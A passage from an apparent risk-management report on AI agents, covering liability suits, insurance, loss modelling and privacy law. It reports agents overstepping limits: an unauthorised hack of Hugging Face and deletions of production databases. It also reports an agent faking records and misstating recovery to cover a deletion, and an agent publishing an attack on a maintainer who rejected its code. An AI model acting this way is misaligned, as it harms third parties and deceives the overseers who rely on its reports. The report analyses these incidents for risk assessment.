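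The court may never decide that question, because LASST was not the victim of the break-in and Hugging Face has not joined the suit. California's computer-crime law lets the owner or lessee of the affected system or data sue. LASST relies instead on the state's Unfair Competition Law, arguing that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. In a medical association's case against Aetna in 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a basis for suing under that law, provided the staff were not simply preparing a lawsuit. Private plaintiffs cannot recover damages under the Unfair Competition Law. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from accessing other parties' systems without permission and requiring changes in how the company develops AI. OpenAI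 calls the suit "completely without merit".

Florida's case largely avoids the problem of intent to hack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1, accuses OpenAI of deceptive and unfair trade practices and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither. It also seeks to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which features to release.

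The state first cited the incidents with agents on September 28, when it asked for a temporary injunction. Among other restrictions, the order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026), the attorney general argues that the state need only show a substantial likelihood of winning, without separately proving irreparable harm. Both suits were still pending when Dickinson Wright reviewed them on November 9. A deployer could face a suit like Florida's even without a break-in, for example if it advertised its claims agent as accurate while its own records showed frequent errors.

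### The AI Agent Accountability Act

A bill in Congress would narrow the gap in computer-crime law. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, and it had not become law by November 9. Under the bill, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and the developer did not put reasonable safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. These conditions would be much easier to prove than intent. A developer that had publicly rated its model Critical for cybersecurity, as OpenAI did with Astra, could hardly claim it had no reason to know the model could hack.

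Deployers' liability is less clear. MeriTalk describes liability for operators that knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage through hacking. But recklessness in law usually means consciously ignoring a risk, and a court would struggle to find that state of mind in software. Hawley's own account, reported in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, refers to users who deploy agents recklessly. On that reading, a court would examine what the deployer knew and what restrictions it imposed, so a company that gave an agent unrestricted internet access after reading about the Hugging Face incident would have a weak defense.

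### Dividing liability between developer and deployer

A deployer may be liable to an injured person and be unable to recover the money from the developer. Dickinson Wright reports that one major provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms bind only the provider and the customer. A patient who never agreed to them can still sue either the provider or the insurer that uses its AI, but if the insurer pays the patient, the terms may prevent it from recovering the money from the provider. A vendor can also be liable itself, for instance as its customer's legal agent. A federal court allowed a claim based on that theory to proceed in *Mobley v. Workday*.

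Negligence claims can reach both companies, depending on what each could reasonably have done. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test in an American case of 1947. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the loss

Suppose scanning patients' wristbands would cost a hospital $30,000 a year and reduce the annual chance of a fatal dose to the wrong patient from 2% to 1%. If the death is valued as a $5 million loss, scanning prevents $50,000 of expected harm a year, so failing to scan would be negligent under Hand's test. Courts rarely do the arithmetic, but they often weigh the same considerations. The test is less demanding than ALARP, which would require the reactor's cut-off even though it costs slightly more than the harm it prevents.

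A risk assessment can itself become evidence in a negligence case. Suppose a hospital estimates the risk that an AI agent will cause a patient's death, then ignores the estimate. If a patient dies, the family's lawyers will use the estimate to show that the hospital could foresee the death. Skipping the assessment would not protect the hospital, because negligence also covers risks it should have known about.

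Product liability puts more of the burden on developers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product-liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed but did not decide whether the company was liable. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 goes further. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The directive counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by a defect, even if they were not careless. Claimants normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. Manufacturers cannot use contract terms to exclude their liability to the injured person.

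The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A patient injured by an insulin agent could therefore claim from its developer, but a customer who lost only a promised refund could not. Deployers are not usually manufacturers, but they can legally become so by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and putting it into service. It is not yet clear how much a hospital could change an agent's tools and instructions before it counted as a manufacturer. National law still governs claims that the hospital used the agent carelessly, because the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

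### Working out the exposure of each action

A deployer can estimate its legal exposure by listing every action it permits the agent to take. For each action, the deployer should record the duty it could breach, who could bring a claim, the largest plausible exposure and any recourse against someone else. The largest plausible exposure is the cost of a bad but realistic failure, including repeated errors from one source, rather than the cost in an average year.

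A furniture shop might have an agent that handles 300 complaints a day and is allowed to pay refunds of up to $200. A customer complains about a scratched table that cost $1,500. The agent replies that the shop will refund the full price and the customer can keep the table. The payment software then blocks the refund because it exceeds the limit, but the customer already has the promise in writing.

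The shop may have to pay anyway. American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return, so a customer who agreed to drop a complaint or a card dispute would have a good contract claim. A customer who bought a replacement table relying on the message could argue misrepresentation, as Moffatt did. The shop's best defense would be that the customer should have known about the $200 limit. That defense is much stronger if the limit appeared in the chat window than if it appeared only on a separate page of terms.

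If the scratch justified a refund of $200, the agent's promise cost the shop an extra $1,300. Suppose a faulty update leads the agent to make such promises in 10% of complaints. If staff notice after four days, the shop will have made 120 promises, worth an extra $156,000 before legal costs. If they notice after one day, the extra amount is $39,000. The table applies the same illustrative fault to the shop's refunds and adds two other permissions.

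| Permitted action | Duty it could breach | Who could claim | Largest plausible exposure | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay refunds up to $200 | To pay what customers are owed | 120 customers it underpays | $24,000, which the shop owed anyway, plus legal costs | None for the refunds |
| Tell customers what the shop will pay | To keep promises and not mislead | 120 customers, and consumer-protection authorities | $156,000, plus legal costs and any penalties | None if the vendor's terms make the shop solely responsible |
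| Order parts from suppliers | To honor contracts | Suppliers | The total the agent can order before staff check, say $50,000 | Any right to cancel or return the parts |
| Log in to a courier's website | Not to access systems without permission | The courier, and prosecutors | The courier's losses, plus possible criminal penalties | The vendor, if the contract allows it |

Data-protection duties need separate rows, and insurance may add to the recourse. The largest figure in the table comes from a permission that a list of payment limits would omit. The $200 cap limits the agent's payments, but nothing limits the refunds it can promise. The shop could have its payment software fill in the amount in every refund message, so the agent cannot offer more than the software will pay.

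The exposure column measures what the deployer might owe, which can be far less than the harm. For example, a federal law called ERISA governs most US employer health plans. In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that ERISA barred patients from suing insurers under state law for carelessly refusing to cover treatment. Patients in these plans can generally recover the cost of the benefit, but not compensation for an injury the refusal caused. If the claims agent wrongly refuses a $40,000 operation and the patient dies, the insurer might owe little more than $40,000 and legal fees.

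## Financial loss and damage to reputation

An agent can cost its deployer money without anyone making a legal claim. Direct loss is money or property lost through the agent's action itself, such as a wrong payment, deleted data or a runaway computing bill. Response cost is what the deployer spends on finding the fault, repairing the damage and dealing with the people affected. Lost business is the profit the deployer misses out on because its systems are down or customers leave.

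Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent told to buy 10 chairs at $100 each that buys one chair 1,000 times. The order comes to $100,000 instead of $1,000, although each purchase is for an ordinary amount. The law firm also warns that an agent stuck in a loop could run up large computing charges within hours. If an agent called a model ten times a minute at 50 cents a call, from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, the bill would be $18,900. A limit on total spending would prevent both losses, but a limit on each purchase or call would not.

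### Expected loss and tail loss

The expected financial loss is the average number of loss events in a year multiplied by their average size. The claims agent makes 200 independent errors a year. If each costs $800, whether the health insurer overpays or a patient goes short, then:

expected loss = 200 × $800 = $160,000 a year

The number of errors varies little from year to year, so the cost will usually fall between $136,000 and $184,000, which the insurer can budget for.

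Suppose a faulty update makes the agent overpay every claim by $300, and staff take three days to notice. At 548 claims a day, the loss is 548 × 3 × $300, or about $493,000. If this happens once in ten years on average, it adds only $49,000 to the expected annual loss, less than a third of what the independent errors cost. But one day of the fault costs $164,000, more than a year of independent errors.

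The expected loss from both sources is $209,000 a year, but the insurer loses about $160,000 in nine years out of ten and about $653,000 in the tenth. Risk managers therefore also estimate the tail loss, the average loss in the worst years (here, the worst 10%). A percentile can leave out the tail entirely. The insurer could truthfully report that its losses stay below $200,000 in 85% of years, even if the faulty update cost $50 million.

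Rare, large losses matter more for an agent than for a clerk because the agent can repeat an error on every claim before anyone notices. Knight Capital's trading software failed in this way. A clerk who misread a rule would overpay only the claims he or she handled. Lowering the claims agent's ordinary error rate would do little to prevent such a large loss. The insurer would do better to have its payment system stop when the average payment rises sharply, since that would end the overpayments in less than three days.

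### Ranges in place of single guesses

The three days and the $300 are guesses, and writing them as single numbers hides how uncertain they are. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) uses ranges instead. The security specialist Jack Jones devised the method, and The Open Group, an industry consortium, published it as a standard. FAIR breaks risk into two main factors, how often a loss event occurs and how much it costs, then breaks each of these down until someone can estimate the parts.

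The frequency of the faulty update depends on how many faults arise and how many get past the controls. If the claims agent receives 24 updates a year, one in 12 contains a payment fault and testing misses 5% of the faults, the frequency is 24 × 1/12 × 5%, or 0.1 a year. FAIR divides losses into primary loss, which comes directly from the event, and secondary loss, which comes from other people's reactions, such as fines or customers leaving. The example below covers only the overpayments.

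People who know the process estimate the lowest, most likely and highest values for each factor. A common way to estimate the mean is to add the lowest value, the highest value and four times the most likely value, then divide by six.

| Factor | Lowest | Most likely | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty updates that get through in a year | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Days until staff notice | 1 | 3 | 23 | 6 |
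| Overpayment per claim | $100 | $300 | $500 | $300 |

Multiplying the most likely values by 548 claims a day gives an expected loss of $49,000 a year. Using the means instead gives $99,000, assuming the factors are independent. The second figure is about twice the first because staff might take much longer than three days to notice but can't take much less. Using the most likely values tends to understate the expected loss when a factor could be much higher than its most likely value but not much lower.

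The assessor then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which software simulates many thousands of years by drawing values at random from the ranges. The output shows how often the annual loss exceeds any given amount. In this example, about 90% of the simulated years would contain no faulty update. A faulty update with both costs at the top of their ranges would cause a loss of $6.3 million.

FAIR does not improve its inputs. If nobody at the insurer imagines a fault lasting more than 23 days, no simulated year will contain one. Its main benefit is a record of who estimated what, so that someone can challenge the 23 days. An assessor can also see which estimate matters most. Here it is the time to detection, which the insurer could test by planting an error and timing the response.

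### Two deleted databases

PocketOS, which makes software for running car-rental businesses, lost its production database in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), founder Jer Crane reported that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted it. Systems at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, then wiped the backups, and months of customers' data appeared to be gone.

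Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway at first indicated it could not recover the data but later restored it, apparently in full. Railway also extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. The lasting damage came from the interruption, which went on for 30 hours according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database. During that time the rental companies were also without their records, although they had not chosen the agent.

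In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that the agent deleted a production database after it was told to freeze all changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover this up. Lemkin said the agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, he might have paid to rebuild the data unnecessarily.

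An assessor who counted only permanent data loss would rate the harm in both cases near zero, while assuming that deleted data can never be recovered would overstate it. Neither company had good reason beforehand to count on recovery, so a deployer should estimate the loss with and without a successful restoration and test its backups to find out how likely each outcome is. These cases are also a poor guide to how often such deletions happen, because the owners chose to publicize them and nobody knows how many similar ones went unreported.

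### What insurance covers

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate such losses well, so their terms are some evidence of how predictable they think those losses are. Many older business policies don't mention AI. Insurers call any protection these policies give against AI risk "silent" coverage, because they neither priced nor excluded the risk. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent.

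Insurers have begun to exclude the risk. Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts standard policy wording that many American insurers use. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) explains that ISO proposed three optional exclusions, effective January 2026, for general liability policies, which cover claims by outsiders.

| ISO form | Harm it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
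|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies for products and completed work |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation. The Insurance Services Office's companion forms CG 40 48 and CG 35 08, both titled *Exclusion* (2025), define generative AI as a machine-learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including code. Any agent built on a language model would meet this definition, even if the harm came from a payment or a deletion rather than from text.

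By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion allows an insurer to use it, but the insurer may not have added it to any policy, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more filings to use ISO's three exclusion forms. Some insurers write their own, broader exclusions. The law firm Haynes Boone found a policy that excluded claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's actual or alleged use of generative AI, and it advises buyers to negotiate such terms.

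General liability policies would not pay for most of the losses in this section, because an overpayment is neither an injury nor damage to property. Cyber policies are more relevant, but they protect the victim of an intrusion better than the company whose agent caused it. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, concludes that a victim in Hugging Face's position could often claim on its own cyber policy, since typical wording covers unauthorized access regardless of who or what gained it. The agent's operator could not count on its cyber policy to cover harm to others, and its professional liability policy would generally apply only if someone alleged a wrongful act by the operator.

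A few insurers now sell explicit cover for agents. Cowbell, an American insurer, announced a policy for small and medium-sized businesses in November 2026. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) lists events that trigger it, including an agent exceeding its authorized scope or acting without a required approval. The policy is due on January 1, 2027, and may cover misdirected transactions and runaway AI charges, according to the National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. A deployer would need a written record of the agent's authority to show that the agent had exceeded it.

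Insurance limits remain low for large companies. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the insurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. The head of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, told reporters that the biggest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover, which is not available.

### Why insurers find the losses hard to predict

An insurer may exclude a risk only because it cannot estimate the losses, so an exclusion does not show that it expects them to be large. Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article in an actuaries' magazine, that there is still no settled way to price the risk from AI agents. Li points out that agents can behave differently in the same situation and often leave too little record to reconstruct what happened.

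Trout and colleagues find that AI incidents are becoming less frequent relative to use, but that the worst ones are becoming more serious. Between 2023 and 2025, their index of incidents grew by roughly 100% a year while their index of usage grew by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. Over the same period, the worst incidents went from an invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. They warn that the data are noisy and combine very different events. Trout also works for a company that insures AI, which has a commercial interest in concluding that businesses need specialized cover. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that the risk of severe incidents falls with the error rate.

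The larger problem is that many companies may suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% annual chance of losing $500,000 because of an agent. The expected total is $5 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will exceed $10 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the companies use one model and a single defect in it causes every loss, the expected total is still $5 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of losing $500 million. It then needs far more capital and has to charge higher premiums to pay for it. Trout and colleagues note that three providers supply the models for over 80% of deployments.

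They therefore advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by failures at model suppliers. A policy with that exclusion might pay nothing if the claims agent overpaid because of a defective update from its developer, but it might pay if the health insurer's own staff had loaded the wrong rules. Bloomberg Law adds that some AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, so the health insurer could lose its cover by switching to a newer model. An assessor should read these terms before subtracting any insurance payment from the tail loss.

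### US guidance for banks

American banks have had official guidance on losses from faulty models since 2011, but the current version does not cover AI agents. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued that version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), on April 17, 2026. In a footnote, they exclude generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", and tell banks to rely on their general risk management and governance to choose controls for any system the guidance does not cover.

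The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that agents remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general, and notes that the regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI. A bank therefore can't treat the omission as permission to deploy agents without controls. It also can't cite compliance with SR 26-2 as evidence that an agent is sound. The guidance still covers conventional statistical models, so if an agent uses one to score a borrower, the guidance applies to the scoring model but not to the agent that acts on the score.

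### Reputational harm to the deployer and to others

Reputational harm is a loss of trust that changes how others behave. For example, customers leave, suppliers ask for payment in advance, or good candidates stop applying for jobs. If people mock an agent's mistake for a day but nobody then acts differently, the deployer has not suffered reputational harm in this sense.

Cursor, the company behind the coding agent that PocketOS used, had suffered from an agent's mistake a year earlier. In April 2025, customers complained that the software logged them out when they switched computers. An AI support agent replied by email that company policy allowed only one device per subscription, but no such policy existed. Some customers posted publicly that they were canceling. A co-founder apologized, and the company began to label AI replies in its support emails. The posts show that some customers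 lost trust, but not how many left or whether they came back.

An agent can also damage the reputation of someone who has no connection to its deployer. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post that named him, accused him of prejudice and speculated about his motives. A court might treat much of the post as opinion rather than the false statement of fact that defamation generally requires, but an employer who searched for his name could still find the post. The person running the agent was anonymous and so had little reputation at stake.

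Harm of this kind can be expensive for the victim. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google over false claims in AI-generated search results. Trout and colleagues report that the company lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of those claims. If a victim sues successfully, the deployer bears some of the loss, and its general liability policy would not cover that amount if the policy included CG 40 48.

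### Share prices as a measure

For listed companies, researchers estimate reputational harm with event studies. They calculate how a share would normally have moved given the rest of the market, and treat the difference as the effect of the news:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a company is worth $10 billion, and its shares fall 1.5% on a day when they would normally have risen 0.5%, the abnormal return is −2%, or a loss of $200 million. Some of this reflects the fines and compensation that investors expect the company to pay. Researchers subtract those costs and attribute the rest to reputation.

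The best evidence on these losses comes from older kinds of failure. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examined companies that British financial regulators had penalized. It found reputational losses of nearly nine times the fines when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, but none when it had harmed third parties. Kamiya and colleagues (2021) found that share prices fell by about 1% after cyberattacks that took customers' financial information, and changed little after other attacks.

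The best-known market reaction to an AI error came on February 8, 2023, when Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value, nearly 8%, after an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard included a false statement about a space telescope. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, so investors may have been reacting more to the new competitor than to the mistake. A single event also doesn't allow a reliable measurement of an error's effect. If a share's daily movements have a standard deviation of 2%, a 1% fall after an incident is unremarkable. Averaging over 100 separate incidents would reduce the standard error to 0.2%, but incidents involving agents are too recent and too varied to provide 100 comparable cases.

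Event studies also leave out unlisted companies and incidents that never reach the news. They measure losses to shareholders, and the British results suggest that these losses are a poor guide to how badly a company has treated outsiders. An employer often chooses the health plan, so a patient whose claim the agent wrongly refuses may be unable to switch insurers.

### Counting lost sales once

The health insurer can measure reputational harm more directly by comparing how many affected and unaffected members leave. Suppose that after the faulty update it asks roughly 1,600 members to return the money it overpaid them. Within a year, 18% of them leave, compared with 8% of similar members who filed claims the week before the update. The difference suggests that the episode drove away about 160 members. If each would have brought in $1,500 in future profit, the insurer loses about $240,000.

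| Item | Cost to the health insurer |
|---|---|
| Overpayments | $493,000 |
| Money that members return | −$300,000 |
| Letters and staff time | $50,000 |
| Future profit from members who leave | $240,000 |
| Total | $483,000 |

If the finance team enters the $240,000 as lost business and the communications team adds it again as damage to reputation, the total rises to $723,000, which is 50% too high because it counts the same members' departure twice. Adding a fall in the share price to the table would cause the same problem on a larger scale, since the fall already reflects investors' estimates of lost sales, fines and repair costs.

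To avoid double-counting, the assessor should trace each dollar of loss to one event and enter it once. The choice of heading matters less, but FAIR offers a workable rule. It counts sales lost while a system is down as lost productivity, and sales lost because customers changed their minds as damage to reputation. A separate reputational entry should contain only effects not counted elsewhere, such as higher borrowing costs or difficulty in hiring. Some of these effects cannot sensibly be given a dollar value. If patients stop telling the insurer about sensitive conditions because they no longer trust its agent, the assessor should describe that effect in words instead of inventing a figure.

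## Privacy harm

A person can suffer privacy harm from an agent's disclosure even when the deployer loses nothing. Suppose an employer that funds its staff's health plan asks the insurer's claims agent about an employee's bill, and the agent's reply mentions that she takes medication for depression. The employer has no reason to complain. The employee may later miss a promotion without knowing why, so she won't complain either, and the insurer will record no loss.

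The reply harmed the employee even if her employer ignored it, because she lost control over what her employer knows about her. Nobody could know when the agent sent the reply whether the employer would ignore it. An assessor should therefore count the disclosure itself as a harm, and record any lost promotion as a further harm.

### Contextual integrity

Patients usually want their doctors to send diagnoses to the insurer that pays for treatment, so secrecy is a poor test of privacy. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from. An analyst describes each flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information may be shared).

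Changing any one of these can turn a proper flow into a violation. If the insurer passes a diagnosis to an employer, the recipient has changed. If it keeps the diagnosis but uses it to sell the patient vitamins, the condition has changed, even though no outsider has seen it.

Applying the theory requires knowing the norms. Goel and Gurevych (2026) caution in *Capable but Careless* that judgments about which information flows are appropriate may vary across cultures, organizations and users. Custom can also be a bad guide, since a company that has always read its employees' private messages could call that its norm. The insurer should ask patients what they expect instead of inferring it from industry practice.

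### What agents change

Conventional software usually moves fixed fields between fixed places, so an engineer can list its data flows in advance. An agent decides what to read and send as it works. That makes it harder to apply data minimization, the rule that an organization should collect, use and share only the personal data it needs. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) identifies three difficulties: working out which data a request in ordinary language requires, keeping irrelevant data out of the agent's reasoning, and setting narrow permissions before anyone knows what the agent will need.

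Permissions that are harmless separately can cause harm when combined. An insurer might approve ten data sources for its claims agent, one at a time and each for a good reason. The agent can then combine the sources in 45 pairs that nobody reviewed.

An agent's memory can carry information from one conversation into another where it does not belong. Suppose a patient tells the agent that she has left a violent husband and gives her new address. If the agent remembers this and the husband later asks about the policy they share, it could tell him where she lives. The law firm Wiggin quotes a warning from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, about systems that retain information "just because it might be useful in the future".

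An agent's tool use can disclose personal data without this showing in its final answer. If an agent drafting a letter to a patient searches the web for the patient's name together with a rare disease, it discloses a diagnosis to the search company, even if the letter is discreet. Agents can also infer facts that no one gave them. In a January 2026 report, the ICO lists unintended inference of special category data among the new risks from agents. This is data with extra legal protection, such as data on health, religion or sexual orientation.

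### A pregnancy inferred from authorized access

In this invented case, the claims agent is allowed to read prescription claims and write to policyholders about their benefits. A 19-year-old on her father's policy stops taking an acne drug that is unsafe in pregnancy, starts taking an anti-nausea drug and has a blood test. The agent concludes that she is pregnant and sends her father a leaflet on maternity benefits.

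None of the three facts reveals much by itself. Suppose 2% of women in her position are pregnant, and the facts are respectively 10, 5 and 4 times as common among pregnant women as among the others. If the facts are independent within each group, then:

odds of pregnancy = 2/98 × 10 × 5 × 4 ≈ 4.1

Together, the facts give about an 80% probability that a woman is pregnant, whereas the most revealing fact alone would give only 17%. About one in five such leaflets would concern a woman who is not pregnant, and a false report could harm her as much as a true one.

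The logs would show that the agent was permitted to read the prescription claims and to send the letter, so an audit of access rights would find nothing wrong. Under contextual integrity, the disclosure is a violation because the insurer received the claims in order to pay them, and the agent used them to infer that the woman was pregnant and told her father.

The theory is less decisive if the agent tells nobody. It might use the same inference to hold a dangerous prescription until a pharmacist has checked it, which many patients would welcome, or to choose which patients to call about life insurance, which many would resent. No information has passed to an outsider in either case, so the judgment depends entirely on whether the new use fits the condition on which the insurer received the claims. (If an employer's agent used the inference to withhold shifts, the harm would also be discrimination.)

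*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) divides an agent's authority into rights to access data, draw inferences, use tools and take actions. The insurer had given its agent access to data, a mailing tool and permission to write letters, but had never decided what the agent could infer. The insurer cannot reliably stop a language model from drawing a conclusion, so an instruction not to infer pregnancy would be weak protection. But it can restrict what the agent does with the conclusion, for example by making the mailing software send letters about an adult's care only to that adult.

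### Experiments on unnecessary disclosure

In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether agents disclose information they should withhold. They ran six open-source services, including email, team chat, a calendar and a shared knowledge base, and filled them with invented records. Agents built on five models then carried out 389 tasks, using real tools to find the information they needed. The tasks involved 1,175 protected facts in total. Three language models judged each agent's final action, such as an email or a post, and the researchers counted a leak if at least two of the judges found a protected fact in it.

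Without safeguards, the agents leaked protected facts in 46.8% of tasks on average, from 33.4% for GPT-5.4 to 58.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They read much more than they disclosed, since 79.2% of the protected facts appeared in material they retrieved. Testing only the final messages would miss this exposure.

| Safeguard | Tasks with a leak | Helpfulness (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 2.60 |
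| General instruction to protect privacy | 43.0% | 2.64 |
| Audit for facts that identify other people | 26.5% | 2.55 |
| Audit for facts the task does not need | 19.7% | 2.59 |
| Audit based on contextual integrity | 17.8% | 2.59 |

In the audits, a second model lists the flows of information in what the agent has read. Before a message goes out, the second model passes, generalizes or blocks each flow. Under contextual integrity, it failed to list 29.5% of the protected facts the agent had read, so it couldn't control them. All the scenarios involved sensitive facts, so 46.8% is not a leak rate for ordinary office work. People have not checked the judges' verdicts.

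Goel and Gurevych found an even higher average leak rate, 67.9%, across 15 agents and 117 scenarios in a simulated set of personal apps. They had searched for scenarios in which other agents leaked, so they use their rates to compare agents, not to forecast leaks. Among agents that completed more than 75% of the tasks, the leak rate, excluding refusals, ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A deployer who chose between these agents by task success would therefore learn little about how likely they are to leak private information.

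Instructions to prevent leaks had different results in the two experiments. When Goel and Gurevych told three models to name the recipient and the norms that apply to that recipient before writing, the average leak rate fell from 51.7% to 16.2%. Wang and Zhang also gave their agents specific rules as instructions, but the agents still leaked in 40.7% of tasks. The results may differ because Goel and Gurevych's agents received all the relevant data at once and produced a single output, while Wang and Zhang's had to apply the rules over several steps. The claims agent's work is closer to Wang and Zhang's setup, so the insurer should not rely on instructions alone.

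Crude filtering is also a poor solution. Goel and Gurevych tested a filter that removed sensitive details without using information about the task. It cut leaks from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of outputs containing everything the recipient needed fell from 63.3% to 22.5%.

### A data protection impact assessment

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller is the organization that decides why and how to use personal data. Article 35 requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. An insurer planning to use the claims agent in Europe could proceed as follows:

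1. Decide whether an assessment is necessary. Article 35 specifically mentions large-scale processing of health data and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions. The claims agent does both.
2. Describe the processing and its purpose. The ICO warns against purposes broad enough to allow open-ended tasks, so "deciding whether a policy covers a claim" is better than "serving members". The insurer should list every data source, tool, memory store and recipient, including the company that hosts the model. It should also run the agent on test claims to see what it actually reads.
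3. Ask whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. If the agent decides physiotherapy claims just as accurately without psychiatric notes, it should lose access to the notes.
4. Estimate the risks to patients. If tests suggest that 0.2% of 200,000 letters a year would disclose something the recipient should not know, the insurer should expect 400 such letters. It should estimate separately how many would reach relatives or employers, who can often do more harm with the information than strangers can.
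5. Choose safeguards, such as fixed recipients and automatic deletion of memory, and repeat the tests with them in place.
6. Consult the data protection officer, if there is one, and, where appropriate, patients or their representatives.
7. Decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. If it is still high, Article 36 requires the insurer to consult the regulator before starting. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can take another six in complex cases.
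8. Review the assessment when the risk changes, for example after the agent gains a tool, a longer memory or a new model.

The seventh step limits the deployer's freedom to accept risk on other people's behalf. The second step is the hardest to carry out for an agent. National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of how controllers can explain their processing, or show that it is lawful, when they may not know which data an agent will use. The insurer can partly avoid this problem by assessing everything the agent could reach, not just what it reads in tests. This also gives the insurer a reason to reduce the agent's access, because each source it removes shortens the assessment.

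### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Refusing someone surgery clearly has such an effect, while refusing them a $20 bandage probably does not. A controller may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. If the decisions rely on health data, the controller needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. When a decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, put their own case and contest the decision.

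An insurer can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the agent proposes. European regulators' guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. At 548 claims a day, one reviewer working eight hours would have about 53 seconds for each, too little to read a medical file. Calling the agent's output a recommendation may not avoid Article 22 either. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it to decide whether to grant a loan.

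Britain replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework based on safeguards. The ICO's draft guidance of March 31, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". People must still be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The change would loosen the rules only slightly for the claims agent, because British law keeps stricter conditions for significant decisions that use health data.

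### Guidance on agents and California's rules

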